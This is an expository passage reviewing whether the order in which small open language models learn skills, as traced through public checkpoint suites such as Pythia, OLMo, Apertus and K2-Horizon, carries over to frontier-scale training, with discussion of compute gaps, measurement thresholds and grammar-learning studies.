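# Whether the order in which small open language models learn also holds at frontier scale

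## How far are open checkpoint suites from frontier training runs?

A large language model is a neural network that takes the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Its predictions depend on its parameters, or weights, which are numbers that start at random values and are adjusted by training. The models discussed below have between 14 million and 400 billion parameters.

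Pretraining usually takes most of the computation. The developer feeds the network billions or trillions of tokens in batches, and after each batch (one step) an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the tokens that actually came next a little more probable. The loss measures how badly the model predicts, as the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token, and it falls as training goes on. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a perplexity of 10 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely tokens. In post-training, the developer then trains the model on example answers, on people's preferences between answers, or by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a checker scores the attempt, and the update makes successful behaviour more likely.

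Large training runs often fail, so developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, that they can return to. A published series of these copies is called a checkpoint suite. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team's report on a family of six open models from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, describes saving a checkpoint about every 250 steps and usually keeping one in twenty. Researchers value checkpoint suites because they show when a model learned something, which the finished model alone does not. For example, a researcher can give every checkpoint the same grammar test, find the first one that passes, and look inside the network just before and just after that point. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) uses public checkpoints in this way to trace how parts of a network come to resolve ambiguous words during training.

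Researchers use such work to derive learning orders, the sequences in which models come to show a set of skills, patterns or internal mechanisms. Almost all the evidence comes from small models. Frontier runs, the training runs that use the most compute at the time, produce the strongest systems, but their developers seldom publish checkpoints from partway through training. Whether a learning order found in small models also holds at the frontier therefore depends partly on how far those models are from frontier runs.

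Checkpoints can also mislead. *EvoLM* (2025) compared models trained from start to finish on 20 billion or 40 billion tokens with checkpoints taken at the same token counts from a 160-billion-token run. The checkpoints consistently did worse, both on general benchmarks and on mathematical reasoning. A checkpoint at 20 billion tokens therefore understates what a model trained on a complete schedule of that length can do. A single checkpoint can also capture a temporary drop in performance. Partway through its later training, the 3.7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model lost about 28 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, and recovered them by the next evaluated checkpoint, with no matching jump in the loss.

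### The public suites

Pythia, which the research group EleutherAI released in 2023, is still the usual choice. It has 16 models, all trained on the same public text in the same order (*Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, 2026). *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) describes it as one of the few model families, and possibly the only one, that is open, comes in several sizes and includes checkpoints from early in pretraining. The table compares it with the later suites.

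| Suite | Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Public checkpoints | Data public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14M to 12B | 300B | 154 per model: step 0, ten at doubling steps from 1 to 512, then every 1,000 steps to 143,000 | Yes |
| Amber and Crystal | 7B each | Over 1T each | 360 for Amber, numbered in sequence | Yes |
| K2-65B | 65B | 1.4T | A series from a run in two stages | Yes |
| OLMo 2 | 1B to 32B | About 4T (7B model, main stage) | For the 7B model, the first at 1B tokens, with many later ones at multiples of 1,000 steps | Yes |
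| OLMo 3 | 7B and 32B | 5.9T (32B model) | Step 0, then from step 1,000, in three stages | Yes |
| Apertus | 8B and 70B | 15T | A series from runs of 2.6M steps (8B) and 1.1M steps (70B) | Yes |
| K2-V2 | 70B | About 12T | Several from each of five stages | Yes |
| K2-Horizon | 0.9B to 375B | 5T (0.9B), 22T (3.7B to 36B), 15T (375B) | 380 in all, 36 to 70 per model, from every stage | Yes |

The LLM360 project, led by the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, produced Amber, Crystal, K2-65B and K2-V2. The Allen Institute for AI built the OLMo models. A Swiss consortium centred on two technical universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre built Apertus. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2026) describe the 70B model as the first fully open model trained at that scale. According to Interconnects, a newsletter on open models,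 version 1.5 continued that model's pretraining with 2 trillion more tokens. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the developers released intermediate checkpoints for the new version too.

K2-Horizon, which the institute announced on 3 September, is the larger of the suites added in 2026. Its flagship has 375 billion parameters, more than five times as many as Apertus-70B or K2-V2. K2-Horizon is also the first suite since Pythia to offer a careful comparison across sizes at modern token counts. Four of its models (3.7B, 7B, 32B and 36B) trained on the same corpus of 22 trillion tokens. The 3.7B and 36B models trained on identical batches at every step, and so did the 7B and 32B models. The flagship is not part of this comparison because it trained on fewer tokens and a different data mixture.

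Two models of comparable size have less complete public training records. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) lists Meta's OPT-175B, from 2022, as available on request and without intermediate checkpoints, though researchers did obtain a set from the developers and used it to compare learning across sizes. The American company Arcee released one raw checkpoint of its 400B model, Trinity Large, at 10 trillion tokens. VentureBeat describes it as taken before the developers lowered the learning rate (the size of each weight update) or added instruction data. A single checkpoint can show what a model knows at that point, but not when the model learned it.

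The spacing of checkpoints limits what researchers can see as much as their number does. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) closely examines changes around step 1,000, which ruled out most suites. OLMo 3 has no checkpoints between step 0 and step 1,000, TinyLlama's first intermediate checkpoint comes after 10 billion tokens, and SmolLM3's checkpoints are about 94 billion tokens apart. The Phase Transition study excluded BLOOM, a multilingual family from 2022, because its public checkpoints probably begin after the event it examined. The 68 checkpoints of K2-Horizon's flagship are also far apart. They cover about 17 trillion tokens of pretraining and continued training, with an average gap of at least 250 billion tokens, which is most of Pythia's entire run.

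Repeated training runs are even scarcer at larger sizes. *PolyPythias* (2025) adds nine more runs for each of five smaller Pythia sizes, each from a different random starting point, so researchers can check whether a learning order is due to chance. It also mentions ten earlier 7B models with different random starts, but their checkpoints remain unpublished. A 70B suite has only one run, so researchers can't check an unusual learning order there in the same way.

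### The gap in compute

Parameter counts say little about distance unless the amount of training comes in as well. The customary measure is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) spent on training, for which a rule of thumb suffices:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. To process a token, the network uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to change the weights takes about twice as many operations, or four more. The rule leaves out some smaller computations and any steps that engineers had to repeat after a failure. For Pythia's largest model, it gives 6 × 12 billion × 300 billion, or about 2 × 10²² FLOP.

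The best available figure for frontier training compute is an outside estimate from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the compute behind AI models. As of September 2025, Epoch put Grok 4, xAI's 2025 flagship model, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The last column of the next table shows that estimate divided by each open model's compute.

| Model | Parameters × tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Grok 4 estimate, as a multiple |
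|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 12B × 0.3T | 2 × 10²² | 23,000 |
| OPT-175B | 175B × 0.3T | 3 × 10²³ | 1,600 |
| K2-65B | 65B × 1.4T | 5 × 10²³ | 900 |
| Trinity Large, at its 10T checkpoint | 13B × 10T | 8 × 10²³ | 640 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 32B × 5.9T | 1 × 10²⁴ | 440 |
| K2-Horizon 375B | 23.6B × 15.1T | 2 × 10²⁴ | 230 |
| K2-Horizon 32B | 32.2B × 21.9T | 4 × 10²⁴ | 120 |
| K2-V2 | 70B × 12T | 5 × 10²⁴ | 100 |
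| Apertus-70B | 70B × 15T | 6 × 10²⁴ | 80 |

Trinity Large and the K2-Horizon flagship are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their weights for any one token. They appear with far fewer parameters than their names suggest because the compute rule counts only active parameters. By that count, K2-Horizon, the largest open suite of 2026, is no closer to the frontier than its predecessors. Training its 375B flagship took about half the compute of its 32B model and a third of that of Apertus-70B.

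The Grok 4 figure is uncertain and predates the strongest models of 2026, whose developers publish little that could replace it. CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* contrasts the K2-Horizon release with the practice of OpenAI and Anthropic, which do not disclose the data and techniques behind their leading models. If the 2026 models took more compute than Grok 4, which seems likely, the multiples in the table are too small.

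The gap looks somewhat smaller in orders of magnitude. Apertus-70B took nearly 300 times as much compute as Pythia-12B, and Grok 4 is estimated to have taken about 80 times as much as Apertus-70B. On that scale, public checkpoints now cover more than half of the distance from Pythia-12B to Grok 4.

Most research has not reached that scale. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) sought larger models with closely spaced checkpoints and used sizes up to 13B, following each for at most its first trillion tokens. Training a 13B model on a trillion tokens takes about 8 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 1/6,000 of the Grok 4 estimate. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) used the 7B version of OLMo 2 as its main model, and *Start Making Sense(s)* tracked attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, through training only in 14M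 and 410M models. One reason is the computation and storage required. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics* calls analyzing many checkpoints of much larger models computationally prohibitive. The weights of K2-Horizon's flagship take up 758 GB, so its 68 checkpoints would total about 52 TB if all are that size.

Runs with similar compute can also divide it differently between model size and training text. OPT-175B was trained on fewer than two tokens for each parameter, Pythia-12B on about 25, Apertus-70B on more than 200, and the 3.7B K2-Horizon model on nearly 6,000. A large model at the low end of that range may finish training without learning things that a small model at the high end learned well before its run ended. *Amuro and Char* (2024), which studies how pretraining relates to later fine-tuning, includes only models trained on many more tokens than they have parameters, partly to avoid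 double descent, in which a model's error falls, rises and then falls again.

### What differs besides size

Even if someone trained Pythia's design with 10²⁶ operations, the result would not resemble a current frontier run. Frontier developers don't publish their training recipes, so the closest evidence on recent practice comes from the newest open models, which differ greatly from Pythia in several respects.

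Training runs differ in the text they use. Pythia was trained on the Pile, 825 GiB of mostly English material. The same project built Amber and Crystal at the same size, but trained Amber on natural language and Crystal on a mixture with a large share of code. Apertus's data covers more than 1,800 languages, with about 40% of it in languages other than English, and its training objective skips about 2% of tokens to keep the model from memorizing passages. Developers also choose the data mixture to suit the model's size. The K2 Team tested candidate mixtures on small models, extrapolated the scores to production size, and found that the mixture that did best at 1.5B was predicted to do worst of three at 32B. The predicted gap at 32B was small, about two points on a benchmark average. Still, comparing a small and a large model from different families seldom isolates the effect of size.

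Much of the newer text is also machine-made. About 10 trillion of the tokens behind K2-Horizon are synthetic, and nearly 17% of its corpus consists of worked solutions that spell out their reasoning. Trinity Large, from Arcee, was trained on 17 trillion tokens, according to the *synthetic pretraining tracker*, an online table of projects that use synthetic data. More than 8 trillion of those tokens were synthetic, mostly web pages that a model had rewritten in condensed form. Training data like this contains many more step-by-step arguments than ordinary web text, from the first days of training, so a model trained on it could well pick up reasoning skills earlier relative to vocabulary or facts than Pythia did.

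In a comparison of learning orders, the size of a mixture-of-experts model could mean either its total parameters or the parameters it activates for each token. Trinity Large has 256 experts, or alternative sub-networks, in a layer and uses four of them for each token, so only 13 billion of its 400 billion parameters are active at a time. K2-Horizon's 36B mixture model activates about one-seventh as many parameters as the dense 32B model trained on the same corpus (a dense model uses all its weights for every token), yet it trailed by only 1.2 to 3.7 points on four benchmarks at the end of pretraining. On these scores, it behaves more like a model of its total size than of its active size, but this is only one pair of models, and final scores do not show whether the two learned in the same order.

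Training in stages may matter most for anyone interested in order. Pythia's models saw one fixed mixture from beginning to end. The developers of Apertus switched to their highest-quality sources after 13.5 trillion tokens. K2-V2 went through pretraining and then four stages of mid-training, a continuation on smaller and more carefully chosen data rich in reasoning, and the scores that LLM360's *K2-V2* lists for each stage show the effect:

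| Benchmark (percent correct) | After pretraining | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 0.0 | 17.6 | 25.1 | 53.2 | 46.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 68.0 | 76.4 | 82.1 | 93.6 | 92.5 |
| Countdown (number puzzles) | 1.3 | 53.3 | 53.1 | 35.9 | 75.6 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 87.8 | 86.9 | 86.6 | 86.6 | 86.0 |

After 12 trillion tokens, the model could solve almost no number puzzles, but one short training stage later it solved half of them. Its grasp of everyday situations did not change. The developers' training schedule did much to determine when the model learned each skill, so the order of learning in such a run reflects the curriculum as well as the model.

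Transitions between training stages also break the sequence of checkpoints. Mid-training of K2-Horizon's flagship model began from an average of four late pretraining checkpoints. For post-training, the engineers made separate copies of the model for five domains, including search and scientific reasoning, trained each with reinforcement learning, and merged the results into one set of weights. There is therefore no single sequence of checkpoints to follow after the model was copied.

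Of the differences between open suites and frontier runs, outsiders know least about reinforcement learning. Pythia used none. The K2 Team reports 4.7 days of it for K2-Horizon's flagship, counted along the longest chain of runs, and 8.6 days of further training on example answers. These durations can't be converted into shares of compute because the number of chips differed. The rule of six can't give the compute for reinforcement learning either, because the model must also generate the attempts it trains on. For closed models, the share has to be assumed. If half of the Grok 4 estimate went to reinforcement learning, the pretraining gap to Apertus-70B would shrink from about 80-fold to 40-fold, and the other half would be more than 100 times the compute used for the flagship's entire pretraining.

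## What would it mean for a learning order to hold at a larger scale?

The claim that a learning order carries over from the open suites to a frontier run can mean at least five things: that a larger model learns the same skills as a smaller one, learns them in the same order, learns them after the same number of tokens, learns them at the same loss, or carries them out by the same internal mechanism. Researchers often treat these as one finding, although evidence for one can be no evidence for another.

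### Five separate claims

A small model and a larger one can learn their shared skills in the same order even if the larger one learns more skills. For example, both might learn to copy text and then to form plurals, but only the larger one goes on to learn multiplication. Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, found something like this in the OPT checkpoints, at six sizes from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They sorted individual next-token predictions by whether perplexity was still falling, had levelled off or was rising. Predictions that had levelled off in the 1.3B model a tenth of the way through training had also levelled off in larger models, but many that had levelled off in the 175B model were still improving in the smaller ones. Xia and colleagues concluded that models of different sizes learn the same things in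 the same order, but that larger ones then go on to learn things the smaller ones never do.

Two models of the same size can also learn the same skills in different orders if the training signal covers one skill less. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained models on chess games and excluded 90% of the replies to check from the loss. Those moves stayed in the input, but the models received no correction on them. The models still learned to escape check, but later. When they reached a fixed level of the skill, their loss on all other positions was 0.40 nats lower than when models trained on every move reached that level (a nat is the unit of loss under natural logarithms). If the change leaves other skills alone, any skill that normally appears within that interval would now come before escaping check.

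Models can learn tasks in the same order but at different points in training. In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, tasks appeared in much the same sequence across models that reached them at quite different token counts. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, found closer agreement on timing for four simple tasks in Pythia. The exception was a task in which the model is given a sentence where John and Mary go to a shop and John hands over a drink, and must name Mary as the recipient. Models from 410M to 2.8B parameters learned this fastest, and the 6.9B and 12B models learned it more slowly.

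If a small and a large model both begin to add correctly after 10 billion tokens, that does not establish that they add in the same way. *Learning to grok* (2024) studied small transformers on modular arithmetic, which works with remainders after division, and found that the algorithm shifted in deeper models. Even a single model can use several methods. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) found that Gemma-2-2b, a small model from Google, performs substantially different computations on closely related kinds of two-number arithmetic. "The same way" could also mean either the same algorithm or the same components. Tigges and colleagues traced circuits in models up to 2.8B parameters and found similar algorithms at every size, but different attention heads carried them out and the larger models used more components.

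Comparing when models learn the same skill requires defining that skill, because different measures can disagree. Marosi and Antal trained a 64-million-parameter chess model with replies to check excluded from its loss. When in check, it gave 48% of its probability to moves that ignored the check, against 2% for a model trained normally. Yet when they ranked only the legal replies, its top choice matched the move played in the game 64% of the time, compared with 68% for the normal model and 30% expected by chance. The model therefore lacks the skill by the first measure but nearly has it by the second. In-context learning raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025) found that different aspects of it develop differently across Pythia's sizes and checkpoints, and *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) analyses how its behaviour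 differs with model scale. Reporting a single onset for in-context learning would average over these differences.

### How the training clock changes the verdict

To say when a model learned a skill, a researcher has to choose a measure of training progress, such as steps, tokens, compute or loss. Within a run, the first three rise together and the loss mostly falls, so the choice makes little difference to the order in which one model learns its skills. But it can change the conclusion about whether two models learned a skill at the same time.

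Steps are the least useful measure of training progress for comparing runs, because a step can cover any number of tokens. When Marosi and Antal restored a withheld skill with batches a quarter of the size, the model needed 1.1 to 1.65 times as many tokens but 4.3 to 6.6 times as many steps. OPT's batch sizes and step counts also differed across model sizes.

Tokens and loss disagree for a deeper reason. In the toy transformers of *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), larger models lowered their loss earlier in training than smaller ones. The most widely used scaling law, as Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) give it in *Small-Scale Experiments*, has the form

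loss = ε + ζ / p^ι + η / d^κ

where p is the number of parameters, d is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are constants that researchers fit to data. The first term is a floor that no model gets below. The second shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it sees more text. The law describes finished runs, so it is only a rough guide to points within a run, but it shows how the clocks come apart.

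This example uses invented constants for the loss: a floor of 2, a size term of 0.4 for a small model and 0.1 for one with ten times as many parameters, and a data term of 1/√d, where d is in billions of tokens. It also assumes that each skill appears at a fixed loss, regardless of model size.

| Loss at which the skill appears | Tokens, small model | Tokens, large model | Large model's compute, as a multiple of the small model's |
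|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0.8B | 0.5B | 6 |
| 2.6 | 25B | 4B | 1.6 |
| 2.4 | Never | 11B | No comparison |

In this pair of runs, the two models learn the first two skills at exactly the same loss, but the large model learns them after fewer tokens and more compute.

The example also suggests how two findings could both be correct: that skills appear at the same token count in models of different sizes, and that they appear at the same loss. Loss falls steeply at first, so two models of different sizes reach the same loss at nearly the same token count. A study that sampled checkpoints every 20 billion tokens could not tell these two points apart. Later the curves flatten, and closing the same gap in loss takes far more text. The skills that Tigges and colleagues followed depend on components that mostly form within the first 10 billion of Pythia's 300 billion tokens, when matching token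 counts are easiest to find. Once the loss curves have separated, a skill cannot appear at both the same token count and the same loss in two models of different sizes.

A loss clock has the strong advantage of making models of different sizes comparable. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that models with equal pretraining loss perform equally well on a range of tasks, whatever their size, if the data, tokenizer and architecture are held fixed. Lourie and colleagues rely on later work in which only the data had to stay fixed. Marosi and Antal's chess result fits this. When they withheld 90% of the replies to check, the resulting delay, measured in loss, changed by at most 0.03 nats for each tenfold increase in size, from 9.7 million to 3 billion parameters.

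The condition on data is hard to meet at the frontier. A loss of 2 on mostly English web text and a loss of 2 on a mixture rich in synthetic worked solutions are averages over different material, so they may not correspond to the same skills. Measuring both models on the same test text would help, but they would still have been trained on different data.

### Absolute and relative thresholds

The onset of a skill also depends on the score that counts as having learned it. This threshold can be absolute, such as 80% accuracy, or relative, such as half of the best score the model ever reaches on that task. The two kinds of threshold can put the same skills in opposite orders.

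Suppose a small model's accuracy on capital cities climbs quickly to 30% and stays there, while its accuracy on plurals climbs slowly to 100%. A relative threshold of half the best score puts capitals first, because they pass 15% well before plurals pass 50%. In a larger model that ends near 100% on both, plurals might pass the halfway mark first. The order then appears to change with size, but mostly because the small model's final score on capitals is poor. An absolute threshold of 80% puts plurals first in both models and shows that the small one never learned capitals.

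*What do Language Models Learn and When?* reports that agreement between models fell sharply under relative thresholds, and gives the similar explanation that a weak model can pass a relative threshold without any real competence. That is a good reason to prefer absolute thresholds, but a fixed score can be easy on one test and unattainable on another, perhaps because some of the answer key is wrong. Relative thresholds also make comparisons with frontier runs harder, because a model's best score can keep rising as its run continues. Extending the run could therefore move the onset later, even though the earlier checkpoints had not changed.

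### What a rank correlation can hide

Most studies summarise agreement between two orders with Spearman's rank correlation, ρ. Each model's skills receive ranks from 1 for the first learned to n for the last. If no two skills tie,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a skill's ranks in the two models. Identical orders give 1, unrelated orders give about 0, and a complete reversal gives −1.

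If two orderings of five skills differ only by a swap of two neighbours, those two skills each differ in rank by 1 and the other three by 0. The sum of squared differences is 2, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Most people would call that close agreement.

Suppose two models learn ten skills, five easy and five hard. Both learn every easy skill before any hard one, but within each group of five, the second model's order is the reverse of the first's. The rank differences in each group are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, whose squares sum to 40. The total is 80, so ρ = 1 − 480/990, or about 0.52. ρ is therefore moderately positive even though the models learn every pair of similarly difficult skills in opposite orders.

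ρ is inflated more when the skills vary more in difficulty. If twenty skills fall into four difficulty tiers of five, reversing the order within each tier still gives a ρ of about 0.88, almost as high as for the single swap. A task list that runs from copying a string to multi-step arithmetic is likely to have such tiers. A high ρ on a list like that is good evidence that hard skills follow easy ones at both sizes, but weak evidence about which of two similarly difficult skills comes first. Computing ρ separately within narrow bands of difficulty would test whether the order of similarly difficult skills also holds.

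A difference between two model sizes also means little unless it exceeds the difference between two random seeds. Runs in *PolyPythias* that differ only in their seed agree moderately on individual multiple-choice answers, with a score of about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Skills that small models never reach

A skill that a small model never learns has no onset, so it can't be ranked in that model's learning order. In PolyPythias, accuracy on four harder benchmarks, including a set of school science questions and a test of pronoun resolution, stayed near chance at every size up to 410M. The scaling law gives one reason. In the invented example, the small model's loss approaches 2.4 but never reaches it, however much text the model is trained on, so the model can't learn any skill that needs a loss of 2.4 or lower.

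Researchers can drop such skills, which restricts the comparison to easy material, or keep them in a shared last place. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* keeps them, giving every task that a model has not learned by the end of a trillion-token run the same onset of 1,001 billion tokens. This convention is reasonable, but its effects on ρ are easy to overlook. The skills tied for last place each get the average of the ranks they occupy, and ρ is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks.

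Suppose that, of the ten skills, a small model learns the five easy ones and none of the hard ones, while a large model learns all ten, with the easy five in the same order as the small model. Then ρ is about 0.94 whatever order the large model learns the hard five in, because those five are tied in the small model's ranking. Two small models that both fail the hard five and learn the easy five in opposite orders would still have a ρ of 0.72.

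The most serious limit on applying small-model results at larger scale is that the skills smaller models have not reached are the ones of most interest at the frontier. For example, K2-V2 scored zero on competition mathematics after pretraining. Du and colleagues found that performance on some tasks stays at chance until the loss falls below a particular value, even with continuous measures. They concluded that researchers cannot predict such abilities by extrapolating performance trends from models whose loss is still above that value.

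Models that score near the floor on a skill can still differ widely in how close they are to learning it. Marosi and Antal took models trained without a particular skill, all scoring near the bottom on it, and measured how much data each needed to acquire it. The scores correctly identified which of two models needed more data only 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. A measure based on how well a normally trained model performs at the same loss was right 85% of the time. Because that measure requires a normally trained model for comparison, it cannot rank skills that no model has learned yet.

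### A half-trained large model is not a finished small one

*EvoLM* gives reason to be careful about working around the shortage of frontier checkpoints by treating a finished small model as a stand-in for an early stage of a large one. The scores in its comparison match those of the project's 1B model, so the gaps it found come from the training schedule and not from size. After pretraining, each model had one pass over 100,000 example questions and answers before attempting the two easiest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems.

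| Tokens seen | Training run | General benchmarks (% correct) | MATH level 1 (% solved in 16 attempts) | MATH level 2 (% solved in 16 attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20B | Complete | 46.4 | 17.9 | 15.1 |
| 20B | Cut from a 160B run | 46.1 | 11.4 | 12.6 |
| 40B | Complete | 49.4 | 18.0 | 14.9 |
| 40B | Cut from a 160B run | 49.1 | 9.4 | 8.7 |

The differences on general benchmarks are about 0.3 points, too small to separate from chance with one run of each kind. On mathematics, the cut checkpoints solved between a sixth and almost a half fewer problems. The checkpoint cut at 40 billion tokens did worse than the one cut at 20 billion, so these low scores are probably quite noisy. Still, the cut checkpoints did worse in every comparison. *EvoLM* attributes the gap to learning-rate decay and data repetition. Developers usually shrink the weight updates towards the end of a run, which lets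 the model settle, and a checkpoint from the middle has not been through that stage.

A finished small model and an early checkpoint of a large one therefore differ in schedule as well as size, and either difference could move a skill across a threshold. Comparing checkpoints from runs with the same schedule avoids this problem. The Pythia models all follow one schedule, so two of them at the same step are at the same stage of it. A frontier run and a small open run will seldom have matching schedules.

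Poor tuning can produce a similar illusion. Lourie and colleagues trained models with randomly chosen settings, such as learning rates, and measured what share came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss. The share was 7.9% at 4 million parameters and 28.1% at 134 million, so small models are easier to train badly. If a researcher trains every size with the same untuned settings, the small models may fall further short of what they could do, and a skill that seems to need a larger model may only need better settings.

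## Do larger models learn words, grammar and skills in the same order?

Grammar is a convenient first test of learning order because even small models learn much of it and researchers can check a model's grammar without asking it to follow instructions.

### Grammar and word forms

*The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues, 2021) used BLiMP, a test with 67 grammatical challenges of 1,000 sentence pairs each. One sentence in each pair is correct and the other contains a single error, and the model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. For example, it should give "Galileo had talked to Bell" a higher probability than "This car had talked to Bell". The researchers trained small versions of GPT-2, a 2019 model design from OpenAI, on English Wikipedia and a large collection of books. Four copies had four layers and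 different random initial weights, and one copy had twelve layers.

Choshen and colleagues recorded each model's accuracy on all 67 challenges at every checkpoint and correlated these accuracies between models. The four copies of the smaller model agreed very closely from about step 10,000, when their perplexity was still 10.9, compared with 6.7 by step 70,000. Because the two model sizes learned at different speeds, the researchers compared them at checkpoints with matching perplexity instead of matching steps. The correlation between the two sizes stayed above 0.9 throughout training. They also mostly agreed on individual sentence pairs, with a chance-corrected score of 0.83.

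These figures show which challenges are easy or hard at a given perplexity, but not the onset of each one. If the models' accuracies match at every perplexity, the models pass any accuracy threshold on the challenges in the same order. With a correlation of 0.9, however, challenges of similar difficulty could still swap places.

The correlation was highest when two models had about the same average accuracy, and it fell as the gap between them grew. Choshen and colleagues concluded that models follow nearly the same path as they learn, so a model's average score is enough to predict which grammatical phenomena it has learned, and its size only affects how far along the path it gets. To check that the test itself does not force this pattern, they made the same comparison with a 5-gram model, which predicts a word by counting how often it followed the previous four words. In that comparison,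 equal average scores did not bring a high correlation. Neural networks therefore share some tendency that a model based on counting lacks.

Agreement was weaker with finished models that other groups had trained, at about 0.6 to 0.8. GPT-2 large (774 million parameters) was the least similar. Even an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads text one word at a time, was closer to the small GPT-2 models than GPT-2 large was. Choshen and colleagues retrained the four-layer model on the same kind of web text as GPT-2 large, but the ranking stayed the same. GPT-2 large's lower agreement may reflect its size, but the single-line account also predicts it. The four-layer model's best average accuracy was 67%, so it probably stopped well before the point that GPT-2 large had reached. The comparison used only the finished GPT-2 large, and checkpoints from its training would show whether it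 once had the small model's strengths and weaknesses.

Some challenges have no clear onset. Accuracy on a few of them started high and later fell almost to zero. In one of these, a model can get every pair right by always preferring "she" to "herself", and the networks probably do this early in training, when their predictions still resemble word frequencies. A researcher who recorded the first checkpoint above 80% would conclude that the model had learned the rule at the very start of training and would miss the later decline.

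In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied models of up to 12 billion parameters with a much smaller test. They wrote 32 short prompts about word forms, such as "I love", and compared the probability of a correct ending ("books.") with that of an incorrect one ("book."). In Pythia, the correct endings began to gain probability by about 100 million tokens in both the 70M and 12B models, and levelled off between 1 and 10 billion tokens. By the end of training, the models gave the correct form 30 to 35 times the probability of the incorrect one. OLMo 3 levelled off later, between 10 and 100 billion tokens, and a gap in its early checkpoints makes it unclear when the rise began.

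The paper's main claim about order is that models of every size learn word forms before their representations of meaning settle. The evidence about when meaning settles is weaker. The researchers compared a model's internal vector for a test word at each checkpoint with the vector for the same word in the finished model. That similarity has to reach 1 at the last checkpoint, whatever the model has learned, so it behaves like a relative threshold. It levelled off after 100 billion tokens in Pythia and at about 2 trillion in OLMo 3, in both cases about a third of the way through the run. The timing may therefore depend as much on the length of the run as on how models learn meaning.

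Individual prompts gave less regular results. Given "Smiles indicate", Pythia models with 410 million, 1 billion and 12 billion parameters preferred "happiness" to "happy", but the 6.9B model did not. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues interpret this as U-shaped learning, in which performance gets worse with size before it recovers, but chance is at least as likely an explanation. In the same study, three of five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random start failed one of the verb prompts, while the other two passed. The comparison includes only one public 6.9B run, so we can't tell whether a second one would have passed.

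### From word counts to longer contexts

Models' early resemblance to word counts also develops in a particular order. The n-gram probability of a word is how often, in the training text, it followed the n − 1 words before it. For n = 1 this is the word's frequency, and for n = 5 it depends on the previous four words. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) compared these probabilities with the predictions of 1,418 saved models. The set included Pythia from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, with the extra PolyPythias runs, and an open reproduction of GPT-2 at two sizes. They also trained 18 small models, six each of the usual transformer and two alternatives that don't use attention, Mamba and RWKV.

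The researchers gathered about 78,000 words in sentences that appeared in none of the training sets. For each checkpoint, they measured how closely the model's probabilities for those words tracked the n-gram probabilities for n from 1 to 5. Every model's predictions first came to resemble word frequencies, then two-word counts, then three-word counts, and so on up to five. This order was almost identical across random initializations, and it also appeared in Mamba and RWKV.

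Small and large models passed through these stages in the same order, but the small ones did not leave the early stages as completely. By the end of training, small models tracked the longer n-grams about as well as large ones did, but they kept more of their early resemblance to simple word frequency. In a regression that predicted a model's output from word frequency, 5-gram probability and how similar a word's meaning was to its context, frequency kept more weight in the smaller models, and the 5-gram term gained more in the larger ones.

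Timing was less consistent. Larger Pythia models generally reached each stage earlier, but the larger of the two GPT-2 models reached them later. With only two sizes, that reversal might not hold over a wider range. Tokens explained the timing no better than steps did, because models that trained on about 0.5 million tokens per step generally entered the stages in fewer steps than Pythia, which processed about 2 million per step. Neither the number of steps nor the number of tokens is therefore enough to predict when a new model will reach a given stage.

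The three simple measures explained 86% to 98% of the variation in a model's predictions when the influence of word frequency peaked. That share then fell, most of all in the biggest Pythia models, but never below half. At that stage, those models were starting to beat the smaller ones on standard benchmarks. The n-gram sequence is therefore a good description of the part of training that all sizes share, but a poorer one of what larger models learn afterwards. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the task of predicting the next word may itself produce the sequence. Their evidence for designs other than transformers comes only from models of 130 to 169 million parameters trained on about 2 billion tokens.

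### A common order for ninety-one tasks

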